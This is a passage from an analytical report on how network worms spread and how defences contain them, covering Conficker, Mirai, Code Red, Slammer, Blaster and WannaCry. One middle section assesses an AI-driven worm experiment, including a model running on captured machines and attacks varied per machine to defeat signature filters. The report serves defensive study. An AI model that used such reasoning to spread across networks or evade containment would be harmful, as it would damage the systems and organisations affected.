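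Conficker targeted both random machines across the internet and machines near those it had already infected. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, found that the worm's spread followed the usual S-shaped curve on its first day, 21 November 2008. The number of addresses probing the telescope peaked at 114,911 in the hour from 17:00 UTC.

*Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2014) counted 430,135 infected addresses for the same day, in 92,267 subnets (blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses). It found that 84 percent of new infections occurred in a subnet that already had the worm or in one nearby. Neighbouring machines often belong to the same organisation, run the same software and lack the same patches.

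The 84 percent figure for local spread is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues attributed a new infection to a neighbour whenever an infected neighbour existed, so they must have counted some successful random guesses as local. An infected machine that changed its address within a subnet would also have looked like a new local infection.

Aben's data provide independent evidence that random guessing started the Conficker outbreak. The worm's random guesses could reach only a quarter of internet addresses, so if it had spread in some unrelated way, about a quarter of the newly infected machines should have had such addresses. Between 01:30 and 05:00 UTC, over 70 percent did. Local spread evidently became more important as the day went on.

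Within a day, the first version of Conficker seems to have found most of the machines it could reach. The highest hourly count before the end of December was 145,586, only about a quarter above the first day's peak. Version B, released on 29 December, could also guess weak passwords on shared folders and travel on USB drives. An employee who plugged in an infected drive could infect a machine behind a firewall, which the first version could not reach. According to the Rendon Group, the drives carried the worm to computers it would not otherwise have infected, including some inside the US government. On 25 January 2009 the telescope registered 1.27 million addresses, about three times as many as on the first day, though this count includes some unrelated traffic.

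A year after the outbreak began, the Rendon Group put the number of infected computers at between 5 and 13 million.

### Why counts of the same worm differ

Such wide ranges are normal. As with Code Red, changing addresses inflate the counts and shared addresses hide machines.

Counting addresses can greatly overstate an outbreak's size. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the botnet's peak size. They got their much lower size estimates by counting only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. This leaves little time for addresses to change, but it misses devices that are switched off or quiet at that moment.

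Estimates of Conficker's size were prone to both overcounting and undercounting. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* reports an estimate by the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers that fought the worm. The group's Andre DiMino conceded that the true number could be higher or lower. Home users might appear several times under different addresses, while a company's infected machines might all share one address. The size of the error therefore depends on how much a worm spreads among home users and how much within companies.

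In January 2009 F-Secure estimated that Conficker had grown from 2.4 million to 8.9 million machines in four days. One sceptical reader asked how the company had derived 2.4 million machines from about 100,000 IP addresses, which would mean 24 machines per address. The Rendon Group later based its range of estimates on about 6 million addresses, with between 0.8 and 2.2 machines per address. F-Secure's early figures look too high by comparison, although Conficker spread well inside companies, where the most machines share an address.

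Different instruments may not detect the same machines. Aben compared the telescope's 1.27 million addresses for 25 January with 1.51 million in the logs of a "sinkhole", a server that researchers had set up at web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. Only 580,722 addresses appeared in both. Together, the two methods found about 2.2 million addresses, and Aben suspected that both had missed a significant number.

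Biologists who estimate animal populations have a rough method for this situation. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked. The sinkhole logs contained 46 percent of the telescope's addresses. If they also contained 46 percent of all infected addresses, the total was

$$\frac{1.51 \times 1.27}{0.581} \approx 3.3 \text{ million}.$$

This estimate assumes that the two methods were independent and that every address on either list belonged to an infected machine. Neither assumption is quite true. Some machines the telescope recorded were scanning for other reasons, which raises the estimate. Machines that were on all day were more likely to appear on both lists, which lowers it.

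Estimates for the later version C show a similar gap. CAIDA counted nearly 3 million addresses on 17 March 2009, while the Rendon Group gives just over a million for April. Part of the difference could be a real decline, but CAIDA says changing addresses may have inflated its figure.

Estimates for Blaster vary the most. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005), in *The Blaster Worm*, give "at least 100,000" infected Windows systems. Franco, in *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*, reports 8 million or more, based on data from Microsoft's removal tool. Errata Security estimates well over 10 million and calls the 100,000 figure nonsense, because the US Department of Defense alone had more infections than that.

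Microsoft's data deserve the most weight because the company checked the computers themselves when they connected for updates, so shared and changing addresses made little difference. Its count covers several months and may include machines infected long after the first outbreak. Even so, Blaster probably infected around a hundred times the lower figure, but only roughly a tenth of the desktops that Errata Security thinks were at risk.

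Published sizes of past outbreaks are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. Counts made from outside a network are least reliable for worms that spread mainly inside it.

### Would an AI-driven worm reach more machines?

The same four factors determine $N$ for an AI-written worm, but an AI-driven worm may be different. Guan and colleagues argue that patching a few flaws would not stop an AI-driven worm.

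The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A worm with one exploit can infect only machines with that flaw, while a worm that can use many flaws needs each machine to have just one of them. Suppose there are 20 flaws, each present on 5 percent of machines. If they occur independently, the share of machines with at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64 \text{ percent}.$$

But flaws often occur on the same machines, because an owner who has missed one patch has usually missed others. If the overlap were complete, the share would stay at 5 percent. For any real set of flaws, the share lies somewhere between 5 percent and what it would be if the flaws were independent.

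An AI-driven worm could also exploit weaknesses that patches don't fix, such as default passwords and careless settings, as well as new flaws that most owners haven't yet patched. Guan and colleagues' worm used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

Mirai and Conficker offer a partial test, because both gained new ways to infect machines after they had levelled off. Mirai roughly doubled with a single additional flaw. The daily count for Conficker about tripled between its first day and the month after version B came out. These gains are large, but far smaller than the independent calculation would suggest for a worm with dozens of ways to infect machines. Both cases involve only one or two additions, so they can't rule out a much larger effect.

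A serious objection to the claim is that a flaw adds to $N$ only if the worm can reach it, and many flaws cannot be exploited remotely. Two of the three new flaws in Guan and colleagues' test give more control to someone who already has access to the machine, so a worm would need another way in first. Firewalls also hide most office and home computers from the open internet, so a worm on the internet cannot contact them, even if it could exploit them.

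All 33 machines in the experiment had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a mostly well-defended network. The experiment showed that one program can exploit many different weaknesses, but it was not designed to measure what share of real machines has a weakness the program could exploit.

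Network separation also limits $N$. Many organisations divide their networks into segments and restrict the traffic between them, so a worm has to break into each segment separately. Conficker's success among neighbouring machines suggests that a network with strong outer defences often has plenty of targets inside, and an AI-driven worm would have more ways to exploit them. But Conficker reached millions of machines in thousands of organisations because it could also move between networks, by guessing addresses at random and by travelling on USB drives. Without a good way to cross from one organisation to the next, a worm would have an $N$ no larger than the number of machines in the network where it started, even if it could exploit many flaws there.

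Hardware also limits $N$. Only 5 of the 33 test machines counted as having a graphics processor that could run the model. The devices that made Mirai so large, half of which sent fewer than 250 bytes of probes per second, could not run a model themselves. A camera or an old office computer belongs to $N$ only if it has a weakness and can keep a connection open to a captured machine that runs the model. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections could cut the device off even after a successful break-in.

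The main experiment did not fully test this constraint either, because a shared pool of processors handled all the worm's queries to its model. In separate trials, the worm set up its model on a newly captured machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Hardware is likely to be the first of the three limits to weaken, since small models keep improving and more computers come with processors that can run them. Better models alone will not open a connection that a firewall blocks.

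## Reaction time: how early containment must begin

The growth curves so far describe outbreaks in which hardly anyone fights back. To add a defence, suppose that people patch, clean or disconnect infected machines at a rate $g$. Each infected machine then spreads the worm for a time $1/g$ on average, and afterwards can't catch it again (unlike the devices that lost Mirai in a restart). Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable machines that are spreading the worm, and $s$ the share that it could still infect. Then

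$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,s - g\,a.$$

At the start $s$ is close to 1, so the outbreak grows at the rate $K-g$ if $K$ is larger than $g$, and shrinks if it is smaller. The ratio

$$R = \frac{K}{g}$$

is the reproduction number: how many others an early infected machine infects, on average, before someone removes it. With an $R$ of 0.8, 100 infected machines infect 80 more, those infect 64, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 in all. With an $R$ of 2, the same 100 machines infect 200, those infect 400, and so on until the worm runs short of targets.

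The threshold can also be expressed as a number of machines. In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) state that a major outbreak happens only if the number of vulnerable machines at the start exceeds a critical value. Patching in advance lowers the $K$ of a worm that guesses addresses, which lowers $R$ in the same proportion. If $R$ would otherwise be 5, patching a little over 80 percent of the vulnerable machines is enough to prevent an outbreak.

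Suppose that owners take a day on average to deal with an infected machine, and that 100,000 machines are vulnerable. A worm that doubles every 10 minutes has a $K$ of about 100 per day, so $R$ is about 100. The owners' work slows its early growth by only 1 percent, and the worm infects half the machines in under three hours. To stop it, they would have to deal with each infected machine within 14 minutes on average. A worm that doubles every three days has a $K$ of 0.23 per day, so $R$ is 0.23. The same owners would halve the number of infected machines about every 22 hours, and could take up to 4.3 days per machine and still stop it. In general, the limit on the average time per machine is $1/K$, or 1.44 doubling times.

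Holding $g$ constant assumes that repair capacity grows with the outbreak, which is optimistic. Shakkottai and Srikant modelled a worm like Code Red against a fixed number of patch servers, each able to deliver 300 patches in the time an infected machine takes to infect one other. In their model, about 200,000 of the 360,000 machines were infected after roughly 7 hours, and clearing them took about 25 hours. When patched machines also passed the patch on, and it could spread at twice the worm's rate, infections peaked at around 1,000 and the outbreak was over in about 5 hours. This faster result assumes that a patch exists while few machines are infected, and that machines fetch and install it automatically.

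### Blocking machines or filtering content

How soon a defence must act depends on what it blocks. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) compared two methods by simulation. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains a signature, a piece of data characteristic of the worm, whichever machine sent it.

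The simulated worm could infect 360,000 machines among the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and each infected machine tried 10 random addresses per second. In the idealised version, every machine on the internet took part in the defence and received each alert at the same moment. The reaction time started again for each newly infected machine with blacklisting, but ran only once with content filtering, from the start of the outbreak, because one signature identified every copy of the worm.

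Moore and colleagues ran each setting at least 100 times and reported the level that infections stayed below in 95 percent of runs. They did not use averages because a few lucky guesses by the worm early on can speed up a whole outbreak. After four hours without defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of machines on average, but the level that 95 percent of runs stayed below was 80 percent. They counted a method as completely effective if it held infections to 1 percent for 24 hours. They assumed that highly motivated specialists would need at least a day to develop and distribute a cure, and judged from Code Red that ordinary administrators could not routinely act faster.

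Blacklisting was completely effective if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering if it was under 2 hours. The first figure follows from the removal model. With 360,000 targets and ten guesses per second, $K$ is 3.0 per hour, so an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find another, and blacklisting it sooner keeps $R$ below one. At the slower growth rate measured for the real Code Red, the deadlines would be about 35 minutes for blacklisting and three and a half hours for content filtering.

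Moore and colleagues write that with any longer blacklisting delay the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine. This is too pessimistic under their own assumptions. If the worm ends up infecting a share $z$ of the machines, and each of those would have found $R$ others, the chance that a given machine escapes is $e^{-Rz}$, so

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}.$$

With a delay of 30 minutes, $R$ is 1.5 and the worm infects 58 percent of vulnerable machines before the outbreak ends. With a delay of two hours, $R$ is 6 and the share is over 99 percent, which agrees with their simulation. Containment that begins slightly after the deadline therefore allows a large outbreak but still protects many machines.

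The time available for containment is inversely proportional to the worm's speed. Moore and colleagues found that at 100 guesses per second, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10 percent (the threshold calculation gives 2 minutes), and content filtering had to work within 18 minutes. They give the infection limit for the 18-minute figure as 10 percent in one place and 1 percent in another, and 10 percent fits the growth curve. At 1,000 guesses per second, content filtering had to work within 2 minutes. For Slammer, whose $K$ was about 7 per minute, the same arithmetic gives less than 9 seconds for blacklisting and about a minute for content filtering.

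These results assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested partial participation. They built a map of the internet from a routing table of 19 July 2001, with 11,582 separately run networks, and placed on it 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected. They then simulated content filters on only some of the networks, with a reaction time of two hours. When 75 percent of networks filtered the traffic entering and leaving their customers' systems, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the machines. Filtering at large internet providers worked far better because they also carry traffic between other networks. Filters at the 20 best-connected providers kept infections to a minority of machines, and filters at the top 40 kept them below 5 percent.

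Even filters at the top 100 providers could not contain a worm ten times faster, making 100 guesses per second. The filters covered 98.9 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm still infected at least 18 percent of those machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the filters came on. A defence must therefore both react quickly and cover enough of the paths.

### How much people slowed Code Red

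The logistic curve fits Code Red's rise well, but not its decline. The curve predicts a plateau, whereas probes from the worm fell during the last hours of 19 July, before its programmed stop at midnight UTC. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) explain that people removed machines from the outbreak and the worm's own traffic slowed it down.

Both had some support. Of about 350,000 infected machines, more than 150,000 had already gone quiet before midnight. There were also reports of routers that ran out of memory and restarted, because the worm sent so many packets to addresses they rarely saw. In the notation used here, the two-factor model is

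$$\frac{da}{dt} = K_0\,(1-a)^3\,a\,s - g\,a, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = m\,s\,j.$$

The factor $(1-a)^3$ represents congestion. $q$ is the share of machines that their owners protected before the worm reached them. It grows faster as $j$, the share ever infected, rises and more people hear about the worm. Zou and colleagues set $K_0$ to 0.8, $g$ to 0.05 and $m$ to 0.06.

The two-factor model closely matches the number of active infected machines from noon to midnight, including the decline. It also lowers the estimate of how many of the vulnerable machines online Code Red had infected by 19:00 UTC to about 60 percent. Staniford and colleagues, using the simple model, had concluded that the worm had infected nearly all of them by then.

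The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data and say they had no way to determine them beforehand. They also had no direct measurement of the congestion effect, which in their model cuts $K$ to an eighth of its initial value when half the machines are active. Part of the decline may also be the usual evening drop in active office computers, since 20:00 to midnight UTC was late afternoon and evening on the US East Coast. The 60 percent figure therefore suggests only that Code Red may have stopped well short of saturation.

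Even in this model, people were far from stopping the outbreak early on. With $K_0 = 0.8$ and $g = 0.05$, the reproduction number starts at 16.

### Automatic limits inside an organisation

An organisation can't make internet providers install filters, but it controls its own machines and switches. Most fast worms contact many new addresses in a short time, so the organisation can look for that behaviour and act before anyone has identified the worm.

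The "virus throttle" from Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol is a program that limits how fast a machine can contact new addresses. The machine can freely contact the five addresses it has used most recently. Requests to any other address wait in a queue, and the throttle releases one per second. Ordinary users rarely notice the delay. A worm fills the queue almost at once, and when 100 requests are waiting, the throttle blocks all new connections.

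In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) tested the throttle on real and artificial worms in an isolated network. It stopped Nimda in 0.25 seconds, after one connection, and a version for Slammer's type of traffic stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds. A test worm that attempted only 20 connections per second was stopped after 5.4 seconds, by which time it had made five successful connections.

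The throttle keeps a worm from leaving a machine but doesn't protect the machine from infection, so partial use is disappointing. On a network of 16 vulnerable machines, Nimda took just over 20 minutes to infect all of them when none had the throttle, and slightly less time when a quarter or half did. With throttles on 75 percent, it infected about half the machines in the same time and had still not infected all 16 after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all. The worm's traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter with throttles on 25 percent of machines, over a half with throttles on 50 percent, and 90 percent with throttles on 75 percent.

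According to *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005), limiting outgoing contacts on 90 percent of the machines in a large network slows a worm only tenfold, because the other 10 percent still spread it at full speed. For Slammer, that would have stretched the time to infect half its targets from about 2 minutes to about 20. Owners also have little reason to install such a limit, because it protects other machines but not the one it runs on. *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2004) likewise found that the slowdown is proportional to the number of machines with a limit. It also found that limits on backbone routers achieve much more, which is consistent with the advantage *Internet Quarantine* found for large providers.

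A worm can also disable software on a machine it has infected. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) therefore puts the detector in the network's switches, where it cuts off an infected machine after fewer than 10 attempts to contact others. The reproduction number, $R$, is then roughly the number of attempts allowed multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. In an organisation where one address in 256 is vulnerable, 10 attempts give an $R$ of 0.04. If one in five were vulnerable, $R$ would be 2 and the worm would still spread. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) applies the same principle to the whole internet by capping the total number of addresses a machine may contact. In the paper's model, the cap limits a worm like Code Red to fewer than 360 machines with 99 percent probability.

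Limits on how fast machines can contact new addresses may only slow a worm down. Weaver and colleagues give an example with 256 vulnerable machines, in which the number of infected machines doubles every 4 to 8.5 minutes under a limit of one new address per second. A limit of one per minute lengthens the doubling time to between 4 and 8.5 hours, which is slow enough for people to notice and step in.

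False alarms are the main drawback, because each one may cut off a healthy machine. Twycross and Williamson had no complaints from the researchers who used their throttle, and it did not mistake any of the legitimate traffic they had recorded for a worm's, though they call these results preliminary. Weaver and colleagues designed their detector to miss some worm activity rather than block a healthy machine, and they report a very low rate of false alarms. However, they tested it on traffic between a 6,000-machine organisation and the internet, and could not get recordings of the internal traffic it was designed for. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several kinds of rate limit and found substantially fewer errors in those based on DNS, the system that turns names into addresses. Programs normally look up a name before they connect, whereas a worm that guesses addresses does not.

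Another way to tolerate false alarms is to limit the disruption each one causes. Zou and colleagues proposed in 2003 to block any suspicious machine at once and release it automatically after 10 seconds. They simulated a worm like Slammer against a detector that took 5 seconds on average to catch an infected machine and wrongly blocked each healthy machine twice a day. A healthy machine lost 20 seconds a day, but staff in an organisation with 6,000 machines would face 12,000 false alarms daily, far too many to check. Infected machines spent two thirds of their time blocked, so $K$ fell to a third. By the growth formula, the time to infect half the targets rises from about two minutes to a little over six. The extra four minutes or so would help another automatic system respond but would be almost useless to a person.

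### When people can respond

A defence that works machine by machine has to remove each infected machine within 1.44 doubling times. A defence that blocks the worm everywhere at once has more time, because a worm starting from one machine needs about 10 doublings to infect 1 percent of 100,000 vulnerable machines. The table gives both deadlines for that population.

| Doubling time | Remove each infected machine within | Block the worm everywhere within |
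|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (Slammer) | 9 seconds | 1 minute |
| 25 minutes (Code Red, July 2001) | 36 minutes | 4 hours |
| 76 minutes (Mirai, at first) | 1.8 hours | 13 hours |
| 1 day | 1.4 days | 10 days |
| 3 days | 4.3 days | 30 days |

Moore and colleagues assumed that people need 24 hours to respond. With that delay, a universal block can hold a worm to 1 percent of its targets only if the worm's doubling time is longer than about 2.4 hours. If people have to clean up machines one at a time, the doubling time must be longer than about 17 hours. None of the outbreaks with a measured doubling time was that slow at the start. These limits are also optimistic because they count the 24 hours from the first infection, which may go unnoticed for some time. Witty also started on about a hundred machines, which were already nearly 1 percent of its targets.

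The same deadlines apply to an AI-written worm. An AI-driven worm would leave defenders more time if it doubled more slowly, but they might not be able to use it. A universal block needs something all copies share, and Moore and colleagues point out that if every infected machine needed its own signature, content filtering would work no better than blacklisting. A worm that attacks each machine differently could come close to requiring that many signatures, at least for filters that look for a particular exploit. Limits on new contacts don't need a signature, but they work best on worms that try many addresses quickly.

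For worms that double in seconds or minutes, only measures already in place can work in time. Brumley and colleagues favour combining a defence that makes each attack likely to fail, for instance by arranging every machine's memory differently, with a system that generates and distributes filters automatically. If the first defence had let only one attempt in a hundred succeed on every vulnerable machine, Slammer's doubling time would have been about 10 minutes instead of 6 seconds. That would still have been too fast for people to respond, but it would have left well over an hour for automatic filtering.

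## Defences that limited past outbreaks

A defence can reduce the number of machines a worm infects only if it takes effect before saturation, while many vulnerable machines are still uninfected. A later defence can still clear congested links, clean infected machines or keep an attacker from using them. Most of the well-known responses to past worms came after saturation.

### Port blocking after Slammer

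The Slammer worm sent all of its packets to UDP port 1434 (a port number identifies which program on the receiving computer a packet is for). Within an hour, many sites had set their routers and firewalls to drop everything sent to that port. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concludes that this filtering reduced congestion but "did nothing to limit the worm's spread". Slammer grew so fast that a block would have had to be in place everywhere within about a minute to limit its spread.

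Slammer was very easy to filter because its packets were easy to recognise, existing equipment could drop them, and few important services used its port, 1434. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for web pages or for looking up domain names, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

Slammer carried no payload and did its harm through traffic, so filters that cleared the traffic shortened the disruption. They would have done very little against a worm that encrypts files as soon as it arrives.

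### Patching after Code Red

Microsoft had released the patch for Code Red's flaw 23 days before the outbreak of July 2001. The worm's return on 1 August gave researchers a rare chance to measure how fast people patch once they have a reason to. By then, 13 days after the first outbreak, only about a third of the July victims sampled by Moore, Shannon and Brown had the patch. At that pace, patching half the machines would take about three weeks, while the number of Code Red infections doubled in under half an hour.

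The sample probably makes owners in general look slower to patch than they were. It contains only machines still unpatched on 19 July, so it leaves out everyone who installed the patch in the first 23 days.

Code Red grew more slowly and spread to fewer machines in August, partly because owners had installed patches between the two outbreaks. But it still spread to most of the machines it could reach, and it took years to disappear. CAIDA slides from 2003 list it as "still going".

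Code Red, Slammer, Witty, Conficker and WannaCry all exploited flaws that the vendor had already patched, between one day (Witty) and six months (Slammer) before the outbreak. The record of past outbreaks understates how much patching helps, because it leaves out the outbreaks that patching prevented, and infection counts leave out patched machines. Qualys estimated that about 70 percent of Windows computers had the patch for Conficker's flaw by January 2009. Patching that share of machines before an outbreak more than triples the time that a worm that guesses addresses takes to double its infections.

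### Blaster, Sasser and the Windows firewall

Blaster broke out on 11 August 2003, 26 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Sasser followed on 30 April 2004, 17 days after its patch. Both attacked ordinary Windows desktops through programs that ran by default, without the user clicking anything. Halstead and Righetti estimate that Sasser infected between 500,000 and a million computers, probably far fewer than Blaster, and report that it had no destructive payload.

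A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a worm to fight it. Welchia, also called Nachi, got into machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. But it sent so many test messages to find more machines that it congested networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and it did some organisations more harm than Blaster had.

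In Shakkottai and Srikant's model, a self-spreading patch stayed ahead of the worm only because it started early and went to machines set up to accept it. Welchia started a week after the worm it was meant to counter and entered machines without their owners' consent, and it is unclear how many machines it patched.

Microsoft's own response had a more lasting effect. Windows XP already included a firewall that blocks connections the computer did not initiate, but most users had never turned it on. Service Pack 2, a large update released in August 2004, turned it on by default. Such a firewall stops a worm from reaching a vulnerable program through a closed port, whatever flaw the worm exploits.

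The timing fits the idea that the firewall made a large difference. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser, all of which could spread without a click, broke out within 33 months. The next major worm of this kind was Conficker, nearly 55 months after Sasser. At the earlier pace there would have been seven or eight in between. (Halstead and Righetti's list shows the same gap, although it omits Blaster.)

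Firewalls also seem to have limited Conficker. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that the worm's original version could infect a machine only if the machine was unpatched, had its file-sharing ports open and was not behind a firewall. Most of the world's unpatched computers escaped infection, probably in part because they were behind firewalls or had those ports closed.

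But other changes at about the same time could explain much of the gap. According to Halstead and Righetti, Microsoft also made its patching service the default for Windows XP in 2004, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5 to 90 percent. The 90 percent is hard to reconcile with Qualys's figure of 70 percent for January 2009, but even a smaller rise would have slowed new worms considerably.

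There may also have been fewer flaws to exploit. Microsoft, quoted by the Rendon Group, described the flaw Conficker used as apparently the first truly "wormable" one found in Windows in several years. If so, the firewall had few worms to stop. The two explanations overlap, because a flaw behind a closed port is less useful to a worm and so less likely to be called wormable.

The firewall probably did much to protect home computers that connected directly to the internet. It protected computers inside organisations much less, because offices open the file-sharing ports so that colleagues can exchange files. WannaCry later spread mainly among Windows 7 computers, which also had a firewall on by default. Nobody has measured how much of the decline came from the firewall and how much from better patching, and doing so would be hard because millions of users got both in the same year.

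### WannaCry and the accidental kill switch

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom for them. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using EternalBlue, one of the exploits in the Shadow Brokers leak. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak and 59 days before the worm broke out on 12 May.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic who blogs as MalwareTech, was examining the worm's code that day. He saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain with a random-looking name, so he registered the domain and pointed it at one of the company's sinkhole servers. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, Neino (2017) told a US House committee that the team found the domain at about 10 am Eastern time, and that the worm stopped spreading after they registered it. Halstead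 and Righetti put this seven hours after the start of the attack.

Before doing anything else, WannaCry contacted an unregistered domain. It quit if it got an answer, and otherwise encrypted the machine and looked for others to infect. MalwareTech (2017), in *how to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks*, explains this as a badly designed attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even to domains that don't exist. An answer from an unregistered domain would therefore have been a sign of a sandbox. Once the domain was registered, the check made the worm quit on every machine that could reach it.

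Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) disputes the story that Hutchins was an accidental hero, because registering domains like the one that stopped the worm was part of his job. Stopping it was still an accident, since he didn't know the registration would have that effect. The attackers probably hadn't meant to build an off switch either.

It is uncertain how many machines WannaCry had infected before Hutchins registered its kill-switch domain. The usual figure is 200,000. Two weeks after the attack, Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by that point, but in June Neino gave a figure of 1 to 2 million. The sinkhole could not record any traffic until the domain was registered, so the last two figures are extrapolations from later traffic.

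These estimates nevertheless give a rough growth rate. If the worm started on one machine and infected 200,000 in seven hours, $K$ averaged

$$\frac{\ln 200{,}000}{7} \approx 1.7 \text{ per hour},$$

which is a doubling time of 24 minutes. With 2 million machines, it is 2.1 per hour and 20 minutes. WannaCry would then have spread about as fast as Code Red. The true rate was lower if the attackers started on many machines at once. At the calculated rates, another hour without the kill switch would have multiplied the number of victims six- to eightfold, unless the worm had begun to run short of targets.

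WannaCry had probably not run short of vulnerable machines. Copies on machines infected earlier kept attacking others, and each newly exploited machine contacted the sinkhole before the worm quit. Kryptos Logic counted about 100,000 addresses in the first two days and 727,000 in roughly two weeks. Allowing for changing and shared addresses, the company estimated that the worm exploited 2 to 3 million systems in this period without harming them. According to Neino, the sinkhole had blocked more than 60 million infection attempts after a month, which could have affected at least 10 to 15 million different systems. These are crude estimates from the firm that ran the kill switch. Even if they are several times too high, WannaCry is the clearest case of a defence stopping a fast worm well before it had reached most vulnerable machines.

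The kill switch, however, worked only on machines that could reach the domain. Some internet providers and companies blocked the domain because malware was contacting it, which removed the protection. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes warnings for network administrators, advised them to make sure their machines could reach the domain directly, or to set up a substitute inside their own network.

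Attackers also tried to knock the sinkhole offline, some with a Mirai botnet. Kryptos Logic kept it running, and larger companies offered backup. Versions of the worm that used other domains appeared about a day after the outbreak, but researchers quickly registered those domains too, and these versions hardly spread.

Microsoft issued an emergency patch for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported. This probably made little difference to the outbreak. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a Kaspersky Lab study in which 98 percent of the affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1 percent ran XP. In Kryptos Logic's tests, XP machines tended to crash instead of becoming infected. A patch for Windows 7 had been available for two months, so nearly all the victims could have installed one before the outbreak.

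Many owners still did not install the patch after the outbreak. The largest wave of attempts that Neino reported came on 8 and 9 June, when the sinkhole blocked about 275,000 at a single hospital on the US east coast. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: End of Year Retrospective* (2017) reports that infections were continuing in December. New computers were catching the worm from neighbouring machines before they could download updates, and many organisations had neither cleaned nor patched their systems. On all these machines, only the kill switch stopped the worm from encrypting files.

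### Conficker: blocking control and cleaning up

Defenders also registered domains to fight Conficker. Unlike WannaCry, which quit when it reached its domain, Conficker used domains to fetch instructions and new code from its authors. Blocking those domains could keep the authors from using the infected machines but could not stop the worm from spreading.

The early versions of Conficker each generated a list of 250 domain names a day. The worm's creators needed to register only one of them to reach the infected machines, so defenders had to block every name each day. At first, a small company called Support Intelligence registered 500 names a day at its own expense. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the company asked for help on 28 January 2009, more than two months after the worm appeared, from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming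 system, and registry operators, researchers, Microsoft and the FBI met in Atlanta on 3 February. They agreed on a joint plan under which the operators of .com, .org and three other top-level domains would block the names themselves.

Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's creators. By that day, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009), the coalition had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

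The worm's creators responded within weeks. A new version, active from 1 April, drew on 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, including .com and national domains. ICANN contacted registries around the world, but some refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale", because adding names and registries makes mistakes more likely and requires more organisations to cooperate.

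Asghari and colleagues report that defenders made two small errors in March 2009 that let the worm's authors reach part of the botnet. The Rendon Group says that nearly a million computers received the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April the worm's authors used the new version to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people paid.

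The Rendon Group reports that nearly all of the 15 coalition members it interviewed considered the blocking a success because it kept Conficker's creators from controlling most of the botnet. These members were judging their own work, so their verdict is not independent. Halstead and Righetti suggest that Conficker also did little damage for its size because it had attracted so much attention that the criminals behind it considered it too risky to use. Some of that attention came from the coalition's work, and the available evidence does not show how much the blocking and the attention each limited the damage.

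Conficker kept growing despite the blocking and the patches. In most countries, the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the coalition formed. Asghari and colleagues attribute the peak to saturation, because it came earlier in countries where the worm had grown faster and did not coincide with any new defence.

The coalition regarded cleaning up infected machines as its biggest failure. Several countries then set up national centres that collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers, and offered customers help with removal. Germany's centre ran a call centre and a website with free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues used Conficker to test whether such centres worked. Its creators had abandoned it, so the rate at which infections declined mostly reflected clean-up.

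They had sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. To limit the effect of changing addresses, they counted the average number of addresses per hour and divided it by the number of broadband subscribers in each country. They fitted a logistic curve to the growth phase, and a steady percentage decline after the peak:

$$b(t) = H\,e^{-\gamma\,(t-t_P)}.$$

Here $b(t)$ is the number of infected machines at time $t$, $H$ is the number at the peak, $t_P$ is the time of the peak and $\gamma$ is the rate of decline. The median $\gamma$ was 0.009 per week, or a fall of 37 percent a year, so the number of infected machines took about 18 months to halve. The fall was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and over 50 percent in the fastest.

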